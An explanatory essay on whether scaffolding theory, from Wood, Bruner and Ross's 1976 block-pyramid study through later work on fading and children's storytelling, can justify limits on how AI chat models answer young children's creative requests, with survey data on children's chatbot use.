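# Scaffolding theory as a limit on AI systems that complete children's creative requests

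## A child asks for a story and gets a finished one

In developmental psychology, scaffolding is temporary help that lets a learner do a task beyond their unaided ability, with the aim that the learner can later do it alone. The psychologists David Wood, Jerome Bruner and Gail Ross described it in 1976, after watching how a tutor helped young children with a task too hard for them. Children now also get help from conversational AI systems, which can produce a whole story, picture or song in seconds when a child asks for one. People disagree about whether scaffolding theory can be used to decide what such a system should do instead, and how much authority the theory should have. The disagreement involves ideas about teaching, ideas about play and the practical work of writing rules for software.

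Suppose a six-year-old asks an AI system to "make a story about a dragon". The system could reply with a complete story of about 400 words. Gus, a small green dragon, lives in a cave above a village and cannot breathe fire. The other dragons laugh at him. One winter every hearth in the village goes out, Gus tries once more, a flame comes, and the villagers invite him to supper. The system could instead reply with two sentences that welcome the idea and ask what this dragon wants more than anything. Both replies are friendly and on topic, and a filter for harmful content would pass both, but the second lets the child decide more of the story.

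| Choice | Complete story | Short question |
|---|---|---|
| Hero | Gus, small, green and a bit sad | A dragon; name, looks and character open |
| What the hero wants | To breathe fire | The child decides |
| Problem | He can't, and the others laugh | Open |
| Setting | A cave above a village, in winter | Open |
| Ending | He relights the hearths and makes friends | Open |
| Form | 400 words of prose | Open |
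| The child's next move | Listen, or ask for changes | Answer the question |

The short question is less neutral than the right-hand column suggests. It assumes that the dragon is the hero, when the child may have had a different hero in mind, and that a story starts from something a character wants, which is a convention of adult writing advice. It also changes the activity for a child who only wanted to listen, because "make a story" can mean "tell me one" as well as "help me make one". A parent in the room would usually know which the child meant from the time of day and the tone of voice, and nobody thinks it is wrong for a parent to read a finished story at bedtime.

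A child can still change a complete story. A determined six-year-old can object that Gus should eat the village. But the child first has to notice that the plot could have gone differently, and then replace a choice that has already been made. With the question, the story doesn't continue until the child invents something.

### What the model has to go on

The software behind both replies is a chat model. Developers train a language model on very large amounts of text until it can continue almost any piece of writing, then train it further to answer messages in a conversation. ChatGPT and Copilot are products that run on such models. The model generates its reply piece by piece, and each piece depends on all the text so far. That text is nearly all the information it has, so unless the child or the account supplies an age, only the wording can suggest that the user is six. A child cue is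 anything in a conversation that indicates the user is a child. The dragon request is a weak one, since a parent or a game designer could type the same five or six words.

A company that offers a chat model inside an app usually places written instructions, called the system prompt, before the conversation, where the user does not ordinarily see them. One app's system prompt might call for cheerful 400-word stories for children under eight, while another's might require the model to ask one question before writing anything. The same model could then return a complete story in the first app and a short question in the second. Without such instructions, chat models tend to complete what the user asks for. A limit on the reply can therefore apply to the developer that trained the model or to the company that wrote the system prompt, which are often different firms.

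The dragon request is an open-ended creative request, which means a request for something invented, with no single right answer and most of the choices unstated. When a child asks what 7 plus 5 makes, an adult who knows that the answer is 12 can hold it back, put out some counters, hear the child say 11, and offer a little more help. Knowing the answer, the adult can judge what to withhold and how far off the child is. The dragon story has no correct ending for an adult to hint towards, and the adult may struggle to tell a child who is stuck from one who is thinking, or a weak ending from one that adults happen not to like.

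When a model writes a story for a child, its story also takes the place of a different one that the child would have invented. The answer to an arithmetic problem is the same whether a child or a machine works it out, so a child who is given the answer can lose only what they would have gained by working it out.

The contrast is not sharp. The request sets some limits, since a poem about a horse would not meet it. Writing a story down also involves tasks with right answers, such as spelling "breathe". A helper could give the spelling and leave the plot to the child, or do the reverse.

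### Three things a limit can be

People who want AI systems to hold back with children often speak of "setting limits", a phrase that covers three different proposals. The sentence "leave the ending to the child" can be used for all three.

The sentence can be read as advice to designers, meaning whoever trains the model or writes the system prompt. A designer can follow it on most days and make an exception at bedtime. Justifying the advice requires a decent reason to think that children generally benefit from it. If it turns out to be wrong in some cases, the designer can change the app.

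If the sentence is used as a test, two people scoring the same reply should agree on whether it passes or fails. One possible criterion is that the first reply to a young child's open-ended creative request leaves the hero, the problem or the ending undecided. The story of Gus fails and the short question passes. But a reply that tells Gus's story and stops one sentence before the end also passes, even though the model has invented nearly everything. A tester can tighten the criterion, but showing that the test is worth passing takes evidence that children do better, in some respect that matters, with the systems that pass.

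For a rule to be enforceable, some body with power over the product, such as a legislature, a regulator or an app store, has to define who counts as a child, how a company is to know, what counts as a breach and what the consequences are. It also needs grounds strong enough to overrule a family that simply wants a dragon story. Even then, people may not follow the rule. The most popular chatbots officially require users to be at least 13, yet Youth AI Safety Institute's *Almost half of tweens have used an AI chatbot or companion* (2026) puts use at 36% among American nine-year-olds. The institute, part of the children's media charity Common Sense Media, concludes that age gating does not appear to be working.

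A theory of how adults help children might justify the advice but be too loose to provide a test, or provide a good test without justifying compulsion. Anyone who cites scaffolding in support of a limit should say which kind of limit they mean.

### How many children use chat models, and for what

Eight in ten UK children use AI chatbots, compared with two thirds of adults, according to *Eight in 10 UK children now using AI chatbots* (2026), published by the communications regulator Ofcom on 24 November. Ofcom surveyed 2,004 children aged 8 to 17 and their parents in August and September 2026. *When Children Turn to AI Chatbots for More Than Homework* (2026), an account of the survey by the online-safety education group Children of the Digital Age, reports that 81% of the children who go online had used a chatbot in the previous six months. Telecompaper's *Young people leading use of AI chatbots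 in UK* gives the same figure for ages 11 to 17, which would leave out the youngest children surveyed, but another news report gives the range as 8 to 17.

According to that report, a Bengali-language article from bdnews24.com (2026) on teenagers who rely on chatbots for decisions, 35% of child users use chatbots daily and 82% weekly. About 54% use them to ask questions and follow up their interests, and 53% for schoolwork or homework. Children of the Digital Age adds that 9% use them for company or someone to talk to, and that children could give more than one reason. Role-play is the closest of the reported uses to invention, and just over a third of 13- to 17-year-olds have tried it with a chatbot.

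An earlier Ofcom publication, *Younger phone owners, the rise of AI, and consumption over creation* (May 2026), found that 56% of 8- to 17-year-olds use AI. It listed "learning, creativity and everyday tasks" among the purposes but gave no figure for creative use. The 56% and 81% figures come from separate surveys, so the difference between them doesn't measure growth over six months.

*How Teens Use and View AI* (McClain, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) reports a Pew Research Center survey of 1,458 US teenagers aged 13 to 17 from September and October 2025. In the survey, 64% said they use chatbots. Of all those surveyed, 57% have used one to search for information, 54% for help with schoolwork and 47% for fun or entertainment. About four in ten have used one to create or edit images or videos, and 35% have had help editing something they wrote. Editing help differs from the dragon request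 because the teenager already has a draft.

Google, which has a product to sell, reports a higher figure for creative use. *Google survey finds UK teens use AI weekly, still trust parents* (Rojas, 2026) reports that creative projects (67%) came slightly ahead of learning (65%) among more than 6,000 UK teenagers. "Creative projects" may include anything from a birthday card to a short film, just as Pew's "fun" may include jokes and quizzes. The surveys show that creative use is common among teenagers, but their categories are too broad to show how many young people ask for a story, and they don't record whether the AI returned a finished one.

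In the Pew survey, 26% of teenagers expected AI to have a negative effect on society. When asked why, about a third of that group mentioned overreliance or a loss of critical thinking or creativity, so roughly one American teenager in eleven raised the worry unprompted. One girl wrote that "people will be afraid to be creative". More teenagers in the survey rated AI worse than humans at writing a song than rated it better. Teaching a skill was the only task on Pew's list where more of them favoured the AI.

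There is less evidence on children under 13, and the estimates vary more. Using a nationally representative survey of 1,211 Americans aged 9 to 17, the Youth AI Safety Institute found that AI use rises from 36% at age nine to 55% at eleven and 73% at thirteen. A quarter of 9- to 12-year-olds use AI at least weekly in their free time. Only 15% of users in that age group enjoy it "a lot", and the institute suggests that children may treat AI the way people treat a search engine or a word processor. If so, many of them may expect a request to produce a result and could be surprised by a question in return.

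Parents report much lower use. Pew Research Center's *How Parents Manage Screen Time for Kids* surveyed 3,054 American parents of children aged 12 and under in May 2025. Pew Research Center's *11% of parents say their child uses a smartwatch* breaks the results down by age, with chatbot use at 3% for ages five to seven, 7% for eight to ten and 15% for eleven and twelve. The gap between that 15% and the institute's 55% for eleven-year-olds is partly due to the passage of time and the institute's wider definition, which included AI companions. Parents also don't know about all of their children's chatbot use. In the survey by McClain and colleagues, about half of the parents said their teenager used chatbots, while 64% of the teenagers said they did. The 3% for the youngest group is therefore probably too low for late 2026, but no one has published a better figure.

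A six-year-old is more likely to speak the dragon request than to type it. The same parents reported that 36% of five- to seven-year-olds use a voice-activated assistant, twelve times the share for chatbots. In the UK, *AI and young people's Everyday lives*, commissioned by Nominet, the company that runs the .uk internet domain, found that 88% of eight-year-olds have used a voice assistant and 28% do so every day. Children can also encounter AI through toys. Common Sense Media's *AI in the Toy Box* found that nearly half of parents have bought or considered buying an AI-enabled toy for a young child. Common Sense Media's *Digital Childhood Starts at Age Two* (2025) reported that one in three children aged eight and under use AI for learning. That figure is compatible with Pew's 3% because "AI" is a much wider category than "chatbot".

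The theory and nearly all of this evidence concern children of different ages. Wood, Bruner and Ross based their account on children aged three to five. Most of the data on use, and most tests of how chat models treat children, cover children aged seven and over. Ofcom's survey starts at eight, the institute's at nine and Pew's survey of teenagers at thirteen. The six-year-old with the dragon falls between the ages in the original study and those in almost every survey. Age also changes what a finished story replaces. A fifteen-year-old who receives 400 words about Gus could have written that much. Most six-year-olds could not, but many could have told a dragon story aloud to someone who kept asking what happened next.

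## What scaffolding theory says

*The role of tutoring in problem solving* (Wood, Bruner and Ross, 1976) gave scaffolding its name. In the study, one tutor helped 30 children aged three, four and five build a pyramid of wooden blocks. The paper defined scaffolding and listed six things that a tutor does. The five-step scale of help and the rule for moving along it come from separate research on mothers teaching the same task, which Wood and a colleague began to publish in 1975. Other researchers later made the withdrawal of help a requirement. The research on mothers and the later work offer more support for limiting what a helper may do than the 1976 paper does.

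### Thirty children and 21 blocks

The pyramid has five square tiers of four blocks each, with a single block on top. The bottom tier is about nine inches across. In each tier, two blocks join by a peg and a hole, which brings two half-pegs together to make a new peg. The other two blocks join in the same way to make a new hole, and the two pairs then lock into a square (Wood, 1986). Wood designed the toy so that any peg fits any hole and any tier sits on any other, which means a child can put it together wrongly in many ways.

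The researchers advertised for families within five miles of Cambridge, Massachusetts, according to *Wood's role of tutors in problem solving study (1976)* (2017), a set of revision notes for psychology students. The study had ten children of each age, half girls and half boys, and each child spent 20 minutes to an hour alone with the tutor. *Scaffolding Analysis* (Sherin, Reiser and Edelson, 2004) describes the sessions. The child first played freely with the blocks for five minutes. The tutor then showed how a pair fitted together and pointed out some important features of the blocks. Once the child had started, she tried to help as little as possible and stepped in only if the child got into difficulty or stopped.

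Children responded to the first demonstration in three ways. Some ignored the tutor and went on playing, some handled the pair she had just joined, and some took new blocks and tried to make something similar. The tutor could reply by joining the blocks herself, asking a child who had made a mistake to compare the result with a correct pair, or simply asking for more like the first one. Two people scored 594 events from videotape and agreed on 94% of them. They counted an act as unassisted if the child had chosen the blocks and as assisted if the tutor had indicated them.

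| Measure | Age 3 | Age 4 | Age 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median number of acts | 39 | 41 | 32 |
| Acts unassisted | 10% | 50% | 75% |
| Success after showing | 40% | 63% | 80% |
| Success after telling | 18% | 40% | 57% |

A build without mistakes takes fifteen joins, three in each of the five tiers, so even the five-year-olds did a lot of trying and undoing. All of the older children put four blocks together correctly, but none of the three-year-olds did. A second set of student notes, *child psychology topic 4*, gives the same percentages and adds that the three-year-olds rejected eleven of the tutor's suggestions, while the older children rejected almost none.

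Showing is the more controlling kind of help, and it succeeded more often than telling at every age. This makes it hard to read the last two rows as support for discovery learning over direct teaching, as those notes do. The comparison is imperfect because the tutor decided when to show and when to tell. The two rows do suggest that how well spoken help works depends heavily on age. Telling a three-year-old what to do worked less than one time in five.

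Stone (1998), in *The Metaphor of Scaffolding*, classes the study as observational. Every child had the same tutor, and no comparison group built the pyramid with a different kind of help or with none, so the study can't show that her restraint helped anyone. The exact percentages are also not very reliable, because there were only ten children at each age.

### Six functions of a tutor

The paper's lasting contribution was its list of the functions the help served. *Scaffolding Principles (by Bruner and his colleagues)* reproduces psychologist Barbara Rogoff's one-line version of each function, and the blocks provide examples.

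Recruitment means getting the child interested in the task as the tutor defines it. When a three-year-old goes on playing after the first demonstration, the tutor still has to make joined blocks look more interesting than loose ones. Wood's 1986 chapter treats recruitment as a particular difficulty in situations that an adult has set up. When a child is already pursuing a goal, the helper instead has to find out what that goal is.

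Reducing degrees of freedom means giving the child fewer choices to handle at once. Twenty-one loose blocks make 210 possible pairs, but if the tutor slides the four largest towards the child and covers the others, only six pairs remain. In the early studies, Wood often saw mothers rest a hand over a block to keep it from distracting the child. Children also tended to try adding a third block to the first pair they finished, which makes the tier very hard to complete, so a tutor could hold on to that pair while the child worked on the second.

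A child may join one pair and then want to roll it across the table. The tutor can bring the child back to the pyramid by asking "can you make more like this?", a function called direction maintenance. Marking critical features helps a child who is still trying but has overlooked something. The tutor might hold the child's pair beside a correct one and ask whether they look alike, or remark that a block seems too small for its place, but she leaves the child to correct the mismatch.

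Frustration control keeps the child from giving up when the task is difficult. If a child has tried several times to line up a peg and failed, a tutor might turn the block slightly so that the next push works. The last function, demonstration, means performing an idealised version of the act, without fumbling. The tutor did this when she joined the first pair of blocks. Wood came to think that teachers could seriously overuse demonstration, but it stayed on the list.

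The list has changed. *The Why?* (Wood, 2021), the text of a 2002 keynote address, names seven functions, including reminding the learner of something already mastered. Stone points out that the original six mix help with perception, thinking and feelings. A helper can therefore do well on some and badly on others. The six also overlap, since holding the first pair steady both reduces the choices and keeps the child on course.

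### Recognising a solution before producing it

The 1976 paper attached a condition to all of this, which Stone quotes: "comprehension of the solution must precede production". The child must be able to recognise a correct result before they can make one.

In Wood's account, three-year-olds who had seen a demonstration usually tried to copy it. If their version didn't look like the model, they dismantled it and tried again, but they almost never dismantled one that did. This showed that they knew what they were aiming for, although they could rarely get there. Spoken instructions also had a partial effect. Children told to put the four biggest blocks together never picked the smallest, and they usually tried to fit pegs into holes, but words alone were an ineffective way to teach them the task.

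Wood thinks that this half-understanding is useful. Young children often believe they can do what an adult has just shown them, so they try it and run into a problem that an adult can help with. Recognition also lets them judge their own attempts. A child who can't tell a good join from a bad one won't be helped by a tutor asking "does this look like this?" In the 2002 keynote, Wood said he suspected that the gap between recognising and producing lay behind good tutoring in general. This is a weaker claim than the one the block studies support about building with blocks.

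This condition allows scaffolding to include showing finished work, because someone who has never seen a joined pair may need to see one before any hint makes sense.

### Five levels of help and a rule for moving between them

The six functions describe what help is for, but not how much of it a tutor gives. Wood and David Middleton had already measured this in their 1975 study, in which mothers taught their four-year-olds to build the same pyramid. The mothers could teach however they liked, and knew that the child would have to build the pyramid alone afterwards. The researchers sorted each instruction by how much control it gave the mother over the child's next action.

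| Level | Kind of help | Example with the blocks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | General encouragement | "Now you make something" |
| 2 | Specific spoken instruction | "Get four big blocks" |
| 3 | Indicating the material | Points to the blocks needed |
| 4 | Preparing the next action | Turns the pairs so that the hole faces the peg |
| 5 | Doing the next action | Joins the two pairs |

Wood's keynote describes the scale in terms that don't depend on blocks. Level 1 includes remarks such as "I'm not sure about that", which show learners that someone is watching without telling them what to do. Level 2 often takes the form of a question. At level 4 the tutor offers two alternatives and lets the learner pick. Even level 5 covers only the next action, so a tutor who built the whole pyramid while the child watched would go beyond the scale.

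Two rules determine how much help the tutor should give next. If the child fails after a given level of help, the tutor should immediately give more. If the child succeeds, any further instruction should give less help than the one before the success. Wood calls a response that follows these rules "contingent". A tutor can break them by helping too much after a success, by helping too little after a failure, or by saying nothing when a failure calls for help. The rules therefore don't support standing back in general, since a tutor who keeps offering gentle hints after the child has failed with them is breaking the first rule.

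Suppose a tutor begins at level 2 and moves one level at a time, as the tutor did in a 1978 experiment. The invented session below has three failures and three successes.

| Help just given | What the child does | Level prescribed next | What the tutor does next |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2: "Get four big blocks" | Fails: picks up a small one | 3 | 3: points to the big ones |
| 3 | Fails: can't line up peg and hole | 4 | 4: turns a block so that they face |
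| 4 | Succeeds: pushes the two together | 3 | 3: points to the other two blocks |
| 3 | Succeeds: joins the second pair | 2 | 2: "Put the two pairs together" |
| 2 | Fails: holds one pair back to front | 3 | 2: repeats the sentence more slowly |
| 2 | Succeeds: turns the pair round | 1 | 1: "You carry on" |

The tutor followed the rule in five of six moves, or 83%. The exception was the repeated sentence. Wood describes this as a common fault in which tutors repeat themselves, often with more detail, and make the message harder to follow. The child in the example succeeded anyway, but the move still counts against the tutor because the score depends on how each move responded to the child's last attempt, not on whether the child then succeeded.

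The example moves one level at a time, but the rule requires only "more" or "less" help. Wood suggests trying level 1 or 2 after a success at level 3. The second rule applies only if the tutor intervenes again, so the tutor may always stay silent after a success.

When Wood and colleagues trained a tutor to follow the rules with this task, she did so about 85% of the time. She was working with one child and one correct solution, using a scale designed for the purpose. It is hard to keep track of what the child has just done, remember what help came before it and respond quickly at the right level, and Wood concludes that effective teaching is as difficult as the learning it is meant to produce.

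The more often a mother followed the rules, the more of the pyramid her child could build alone afterwards. This is encouraging, but a quick and cooperative child may also be easier to teach by the rules, so we can't tell from the pattern alone which caused which.

### What to help with, and when

A tutor has to adjust how much help to give, which Wood calls instructional contingency, but also what to work on next (domain contingency) and whether and when to step in (temporal contingency).

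A tutor choosing what to work on has to judge how much uncertainty the learner can manage. A child who hears "not quite" when six things could be wrong won't know which one the tutor means. Wood wants learners to succeed most of the time, so that when something goes wrong they can tell what the feedback refers to.

The choice gets harder when the child has other ideas. Suppose the tutor asks for the next biggest blocks and the child starts on something else that also belongs in the pyramid. Under the first rule this looks like a failure, and the tutor should point to the blocks. But the tutor could also switch to helping with what the child is now trying to do. Wood says that if one step has to come before the other, the tutor should keep to that order, and if not, the tutor should follow the child. He calls this "leading by following" and admits that switching goals in the middle of an exchange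 is very difficult. By 2002 he and Heather Wood had used the task with more than 600 children and were still seeing new ways to build the pyramid, such as working outwards from the corners, which Wood had not foreseen when he designed the toy.

Wood offers no general rule for how long to let a learner struggle before helping. The answer depends on the learner and the subject, and he came to think the question much harder than he once had. He had to face it when he and Heather Wood tried to write tutoring software. Every commercial system they found waited for a fixed time or a fixed number of attempts before stepping in. In their own program, QUADRATIC, which taught algebra mainly to 11- to 13-year-olds, the learner decided when to ask for help and the software decided how much to give.

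John Anderson, a pioneer of computer tutoring at Carnegie Mellon University, had warned that learners might use such a system to extract answers without effort. Wood expected more children to refuse help than to abuse it. Children who had scored higher on a pretest were more likely to ask for help after an error. Some children made as many as 30 unsuccessful attempts in a row. QUADRATIC gave everyone the same problems, so the weaker children also faced harder work relative to what they knew. Even so, the result suggests a risk in any system that lets the child decide when to get help, since the children who most need help may be the worst at asking for it.

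Stepping in with a question also has drawbacks. In a 1986 chapter, Wood treats questions as a form of control and reports that the more teachers question, "the less children say." The research was done in classrooms, where teachers often ask narrow questions whose answers they already know. It doesn't show that an occasional open question silences a child, but it is a reason not to assume that asking is always gentler than telling.

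### Withdrawing the help

The 1976 definition describes help that lets a child do something "beyond his unassisted efforts". Neither the definition nor any of the six functions mentions withdrawing that help. Withdrawal is more of an expectation in the paper. Stone explains that successful scaffolding was supposed to change the child's understanding of the task, so that the child would need less and less help. The tutor's practice of helping as little as possible fits that aim.

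Later writers turned the expectation into a requirement and called it fading. Sherin and colleagues collect several of their statements. Mark Guzdial, writing about educational software in 1994, considered fading a critical component of scaffolding because students can't practise working without support until it is removed. Bruner had already expressed the idea in 1983, when he described how parents help infants to talk. The adult provides a scaffold and then removes it "part by part" as the exchange becomes able to stand on its own.

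Fading, a decline in help over a longer period, is easily confused with the second half of Wood's rule, which reduces help after a single success. The rule also raises help again after the next failure, so a tutor could follow it perfectly for an hour and finish at the level of help where the session began. The rise in unassisted acts from 10% to 75% in the 1976 figures doesn't show fading either, because the figures come from different children of different ages, each seen once.

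Janneke van de Pol and colleagues reviewed the previous decade's research in *Scaffolding in teacher-student interaction* (2010) and identified three key characteristics of scaffolding: contingency, fading and transfer of responsibility. With the blocks, responsibility includes choosing the pieces, noticing a bad join and deciding that a tier is finished. A tutor who talks less but still makes all of those decisions has faded the help without transferring much responsibility. A tutor can also fade help without contingency, by reducing it every ten minutes whether or not the child is coping.

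The choice of definition affects which programs count as scaffolding. A program that gives every child the same hint every time could meet the 1976 definition if the hint let them do something they couldn't do alone, but it would have none of the three characteristics in the 2010 review. Sherin and colleagues raise a related difficulty with calculators, which help students solve problems they otherwise couldn't. If students will have a calculator all their lives, nobody intends to take it away, and it is unclear whether "scaffold" is still the right word.

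The early work assumes that the task stays the same throughout and divides into parts, and that only who does each part changes. The adult does most of them at first, and the child eventually does them all. Building a pyramid with one correct form fits this assumption well. Later researchers, including Stone, objected that adult and child often work out the steps together. Once the steps can change, it is harder to say exactly what the adult has handed over.

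### Bruner's scaffold and Vygotsky's zone

The Soviet psychologist Lev Vygotsky never used the term "scaffolding", though many accounts attribute the idea to him. His contribution was the zone of proximal development, which Wood defines as the gap between how well a child performs a task now and how well the child could perform it with instruction. Two children who do equally badly with the blocks on their own may have very different zones, because one may gain far more from being taught. Vygotsky regarded this capacity to learn from instruction as central to intelligence.

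The zone of proximal development describes a child at a particular moment, while scaffolding describes what a helper does. The two ideas fit together because help is wasted on tasks the child can already do and on tasks the child couldn't do even with help. But a tutor can't tell from the zone alone which level of help to try next or when to stop helping.

Researchers explicitly connected scaffolding to Vygotsky's theory only after the 1976 paper. According to Stone, the paper made no explicit reference to Vygotsky and used the metaphor practically, with little theory behind it. Bruner knew Vygotsky's work, having written the introduction to the first English translation of *Thought and Language* in 1962, and Stone has no doubt that it influenced him. The education researcher Courtney Cazden made the link explicit in 1979, when she also extended scaffolding from a single adult and child to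 the classroom. Bruner and Wood both adopted the link in the 1980s. Citing Vygotsky therefore adds a general theory of how children develop through instruction, but the rule about adjusting help still rests on Wood's studies.

### The difficulty of holding back

Wood's keynote presents helping as close to an instinct. Ken Kaye, a colleague at Harvard, taught toddlers to get a cookie out of a transparent tube by pressing a lever, then brought in another toddler who didn't know how. Children of 18 months to two years spontaneously helped the newcomer. Wood suggests that seeing someone fail at something we can do ourselves invites us to join in.

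That invitation is a problem for a tutor. After suggesting an action, the tutor has to refrain from performing it and leave the learner room to show whether the suggestion was enough. Wood calls this self-inhibition and considers it a fundamental difficulty in teaching. He says it is very stressful to "deny yourself the right to act", and he thinks this is one reason teachers of young children are so tired at the end of the day.

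His best example of someone managing it is a six-year-old girl. She and a boy had to decide whether they had 18 pence, using a ten-pence piece and some pennies. The boy counted the ten-pence piece as one and ran out at fourteen. The girl picked up the coin, said it was ten, and counted on slowly through the pennies. When the boy's turn came, he counted from ten to eighteen, and the next day he could do similar tasks alone. Nobody had asked her to teach him. Most of the other children in the study were much less skilled helpers, including some who knew how to do the sum.

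Wood concedes that help this well adjusted is uncommon in everyday life, and calls contingent tutoring an ideal that is almost impossible to achieve. Some children in the early studies made extraordinary progress with teaching that fell far short of it. He thinks that a species that could learn only under such conditions would be too brittle to survive, and that contingency becomes a serious issue mainly for learners who are struggling. Every learner struggles at some point, but a child who gets more help than the rule prescribes with a task they find easy may lose very little.

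## Whether the theory reaches creative work

Wood's rule for adjusting help works only if the helper can tell success from failure, which is easy with the pyramid and much harder with an invented story. Wood (1986) himself pointed out in *Aspects of teaching and learning* that the early studies used a well-structured task with a specific right answer, and asked whether their ideas were useful in more natural settings.

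### When no answer is wrong

To recognise a failure, the helper needs some idea of the result the child fell short of. An open-ended creative request has no such result, so nobody can say whether "then the dragon ate the moon" succeeds or fails. If that is right, the helper cannot use the rule to decide what to do, and a system that appears to follow it is applying its designer's taste in stories.

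Reducing degrees of freedom, one of the six functions of a tutor, is also a problem in creative work. A mother who rests her hand on a block gives the child fewer pieces to think about, and the pyramid comes out the same. The child also has less to think about when a helper announces that the dragon lives in a cave and can't breathe fire, but loses two of the choices that would have made the story their own.

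This second point is weaker than the first, because a helper can reduce the number of choices without making any of them. The mother lifts her hand again when the child needs the block. Similarly, a helper can say "let's work out who's in it and leave the ending for later", which postpones a choice but still leaves it to the child.

Some children solved the pyramid in ways that its designer had not foreseen, so even this task was less closed than it looks. Wood concluded that a tutor must always be open to surprise, and that one who can't respond to a surprise at the time can still use it with a later child. But those children surprised him only by their methods, which he could recognise as successful because they produced the same pyramid as everyone else's.

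Wood's advice to follow the child unless one step has to come before another applies better to creative work. Two pairs of blocks have to be built before they can form a tier, but few parts of a story have to come before others. A child can invent the ending before the hero, or name the dragon on the last line. A helper who applies Wood's condition would therefore follow the child's lead in a story almost every time.

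Wood uses Bruner's research on how infants learn to communicate to show that scaffolding can work without a set answer. In a simple game, the adult may treat a baby's chance movement as deliberate, and the baby may then repeat it on purpose. Bruner's motto for the adult was "where before there was a spectator, let there now be a participant". Wood also cites the language researcher Gordon Wells, who recorded three-year-olds at home and found that they started 70% of their exchanges with parents. Wells concluded that parents help language develop by elaborating on what the child has said and negotiating what the child means.

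Help of this kind is contingent on the child's interest and meaning, so nobody has to identify a failure. "Respond to what the child means" is good advice, but two observers could easily disagree about whether a reply had followed it. Wood's original rule was easier to check because it specified whether a tutor should give more help or less, and an observer could count how often the tutor followed it.

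### Judging the storyteller's skill

A defender of the theory can accept that no dragon story is the right one and still hold that children get better at making stories. The helper then aims to develop a skill, such as linking events by cause or carrying a plot to an end. For example, a six-year-old may say that the dragon was sad but be unable to say why. An adult can help the child think of a reason, and any reason will do. This is the best reply to the argument because it explains how a child can fail at part of storytelling without requiring the story to go a particular way.

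Several experiments support part of it. In *The use of questions to scaffold narrative coherence and cohesion*, Silva and Cain (2017) asked 81 children aged four to six in three UK primary schools to tell two stories from strips of four pictures. One story shows a cowboy who buys a lasso and uses it to tie up and rob the shopkeeper, and the other shows a boy who sneaks away from helping his mother in the garden, taking some worms to go fishing. Each child answered six questions before telling one story and after telling the other. The questions covered the characters, setting, feelings, thoughts, problem and what might happen next. The researchers scored each story out of 12, with up to two points for each of these elements.

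Stories told after the questions scored 2.31 on average, compared with 1.89 for stories told before them. The gain of 0.42 is about half the gap between the two school years in the study, whose children were on average just over a year apart. That is a reasonable gain from six questions, although both scores are very low. When the researchers asked about the same elements directly, the younger children averaged 4.89 out of 12 and the older ones 7.50. The children understood far more of the story than they included when telling it, much as Wood's three-year-olds could recognise a good join before they could make one.

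The questions and the scoring covered the same six elements, so some children may simply have put their answers into the story. Silva and Cain regard this as part of how the help works, since a child who is asked what the shopkeeper is feeling learns that feelings belong in the story. The questions had no effect on cohesion, the use of pronouns and linking words to connect sentences. Children with better working memory gained more, even though this kind of help is meant for children who struggle. In *Early narrative skills in Chilean preschool* (2014), Silva, Strasser and Cain had already found that 60 preschoolers told more coherent stories from a wordless picture book when they were asked questions beforehand.

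Scaffolding is supposed to leave the child able to do more alone, but neither of these studies tested children later without the questions. *Promoting narrative skills in 5- to 8-year-old French-speaking children* describes an experiment that did. 84 children told a story from five wordless pictures about a misunderstanding between two characters. An adult then talked with them briefly about why the events had happened, and they told the story again. A week later they told it once more, along with a new one. Another 30 children played a memory game with the same pictures instead of having the conversation.

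After the conversation, the children's stories were longer and included more explanations and more of what the characters were thinking. The gains in explanations and thoughts were still present a week later and also appeared in the new story. The children who had played the memory game didn't improve significantly on any measure. The effect was weaker in kindergarten than in the first two years of school. Veneziano reports in *Promoting narratives through a short conversational intervention in typically-developing and high-functioning children* that earlier studies found a benefit from about age six, the age of the child in the dragon example.

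In all three experiments, however, the pictures supplied the hero, the problem and the ending. A child who left out the misunderstanding had missed something already in the pictures. The results show that adults can help children explain events and that the improvement can last at least a week, but not that the same children would invent better stories.

Someone also has to decide which capability matters. Suppose a child says, "There was a purple dragon. A shark came. They had pancakes. The end." Under Silva and Cain's scheme, this story would get a point for its characters and little else, because the characters face no problem and don't feel or think anything. A helper who wanted the child to explain causes would ask why the shark came. One who wanted the child to bring a story to an end would count it as a success and offer less help next time. Another who valued surprise might be delighted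 with the pancakes. Each of them could use scaffolding theory to adjust their help, but not to choose which of these aims to have.

Vygotsky's account of play offers a standard that comes from the child. In *Using a narrative- and play-based activity to promote low-income preschoolers' oral language* (2015), Nicolopoulou, Cortina and colleagues explain his argument that pretend play always has rules and is one of the first activities in which children impose rules on themselves. Suppose a child has said that her dragon has no fire, and the dragon then burns down a castle. A helper can say "I thought she had no fire" without favoring any particular plot. The child might answer that the dragon found some matches, or that she has fire now, and either answer repairs the story. By this standard, a story fails when it breaks the child's own rules, so the standard applies only once she has invented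 enough to have set some.

### Adults who leave the plot to the child

The teacher and writer Vivian Paley developed a classroom activity in which children invent stories and get very little help with the plot. It is a form of guided play, in which adults set up the activity and children direct it. During free-choice time, any child can choose to dictate a story to an adult, who writes it down word for word and reads it back. If the child pauses, the adult may ask "What happened next?" or "Is that the end?" The child then chooses a part and picks classmates for the others, and the group acts out the story the same day.

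The adult does all the writing, which a three-year-old can't do, but offers little more than general encouragement on the plot. A limit on help with creative work could make the same distinction, allowing a system to write down a child's words freely while restricting what it adds to them. Adults were still taking dictation at the end of the school year, so the activity fits the 1976 definition of scaffolding better than the later ones that require help to fade.

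Nicolopoulou and colleagues tested the activity with low-income children, nearly all aged three or four. Six classrooms used it for most of a school year, usually once or twice a week, while seven carried on as usual. Of the 216 children who started, 149 stayed all year. The children in the storytelling classes improved more in understanding stories, in awareness of print and words, in pretending and in self-regulation, and they disrupted other children's play less. Most of these benefits were greater for children who told more stories, although those children may also have differed from the others in ways that helped them. None of the study's 11 measures assessed the stories the children invented.

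McNamee and colleagues had scored invented stories in 1985, in a smaller study that the 2015 paper describes. Children in ten classes dictated stories twice a week for 12 weeks, but only five of the classes acted them out. Among four- and five-year-olds, stories became more complex and coherent in the acting classes than in the others. The three-year-olds showed little difference. McNamee and colleagues didn't test these differences for statistical significance, so the result is only suggestive. If it is right, having an adult write the stories down isn't enough, and children's stories improve partly because their friends are going to perform them. The children in the acting classes also borrowed more from one another. Wood's scale doesn't include this kind of help from other children, and a chat model talking to one child can't easily provide it.

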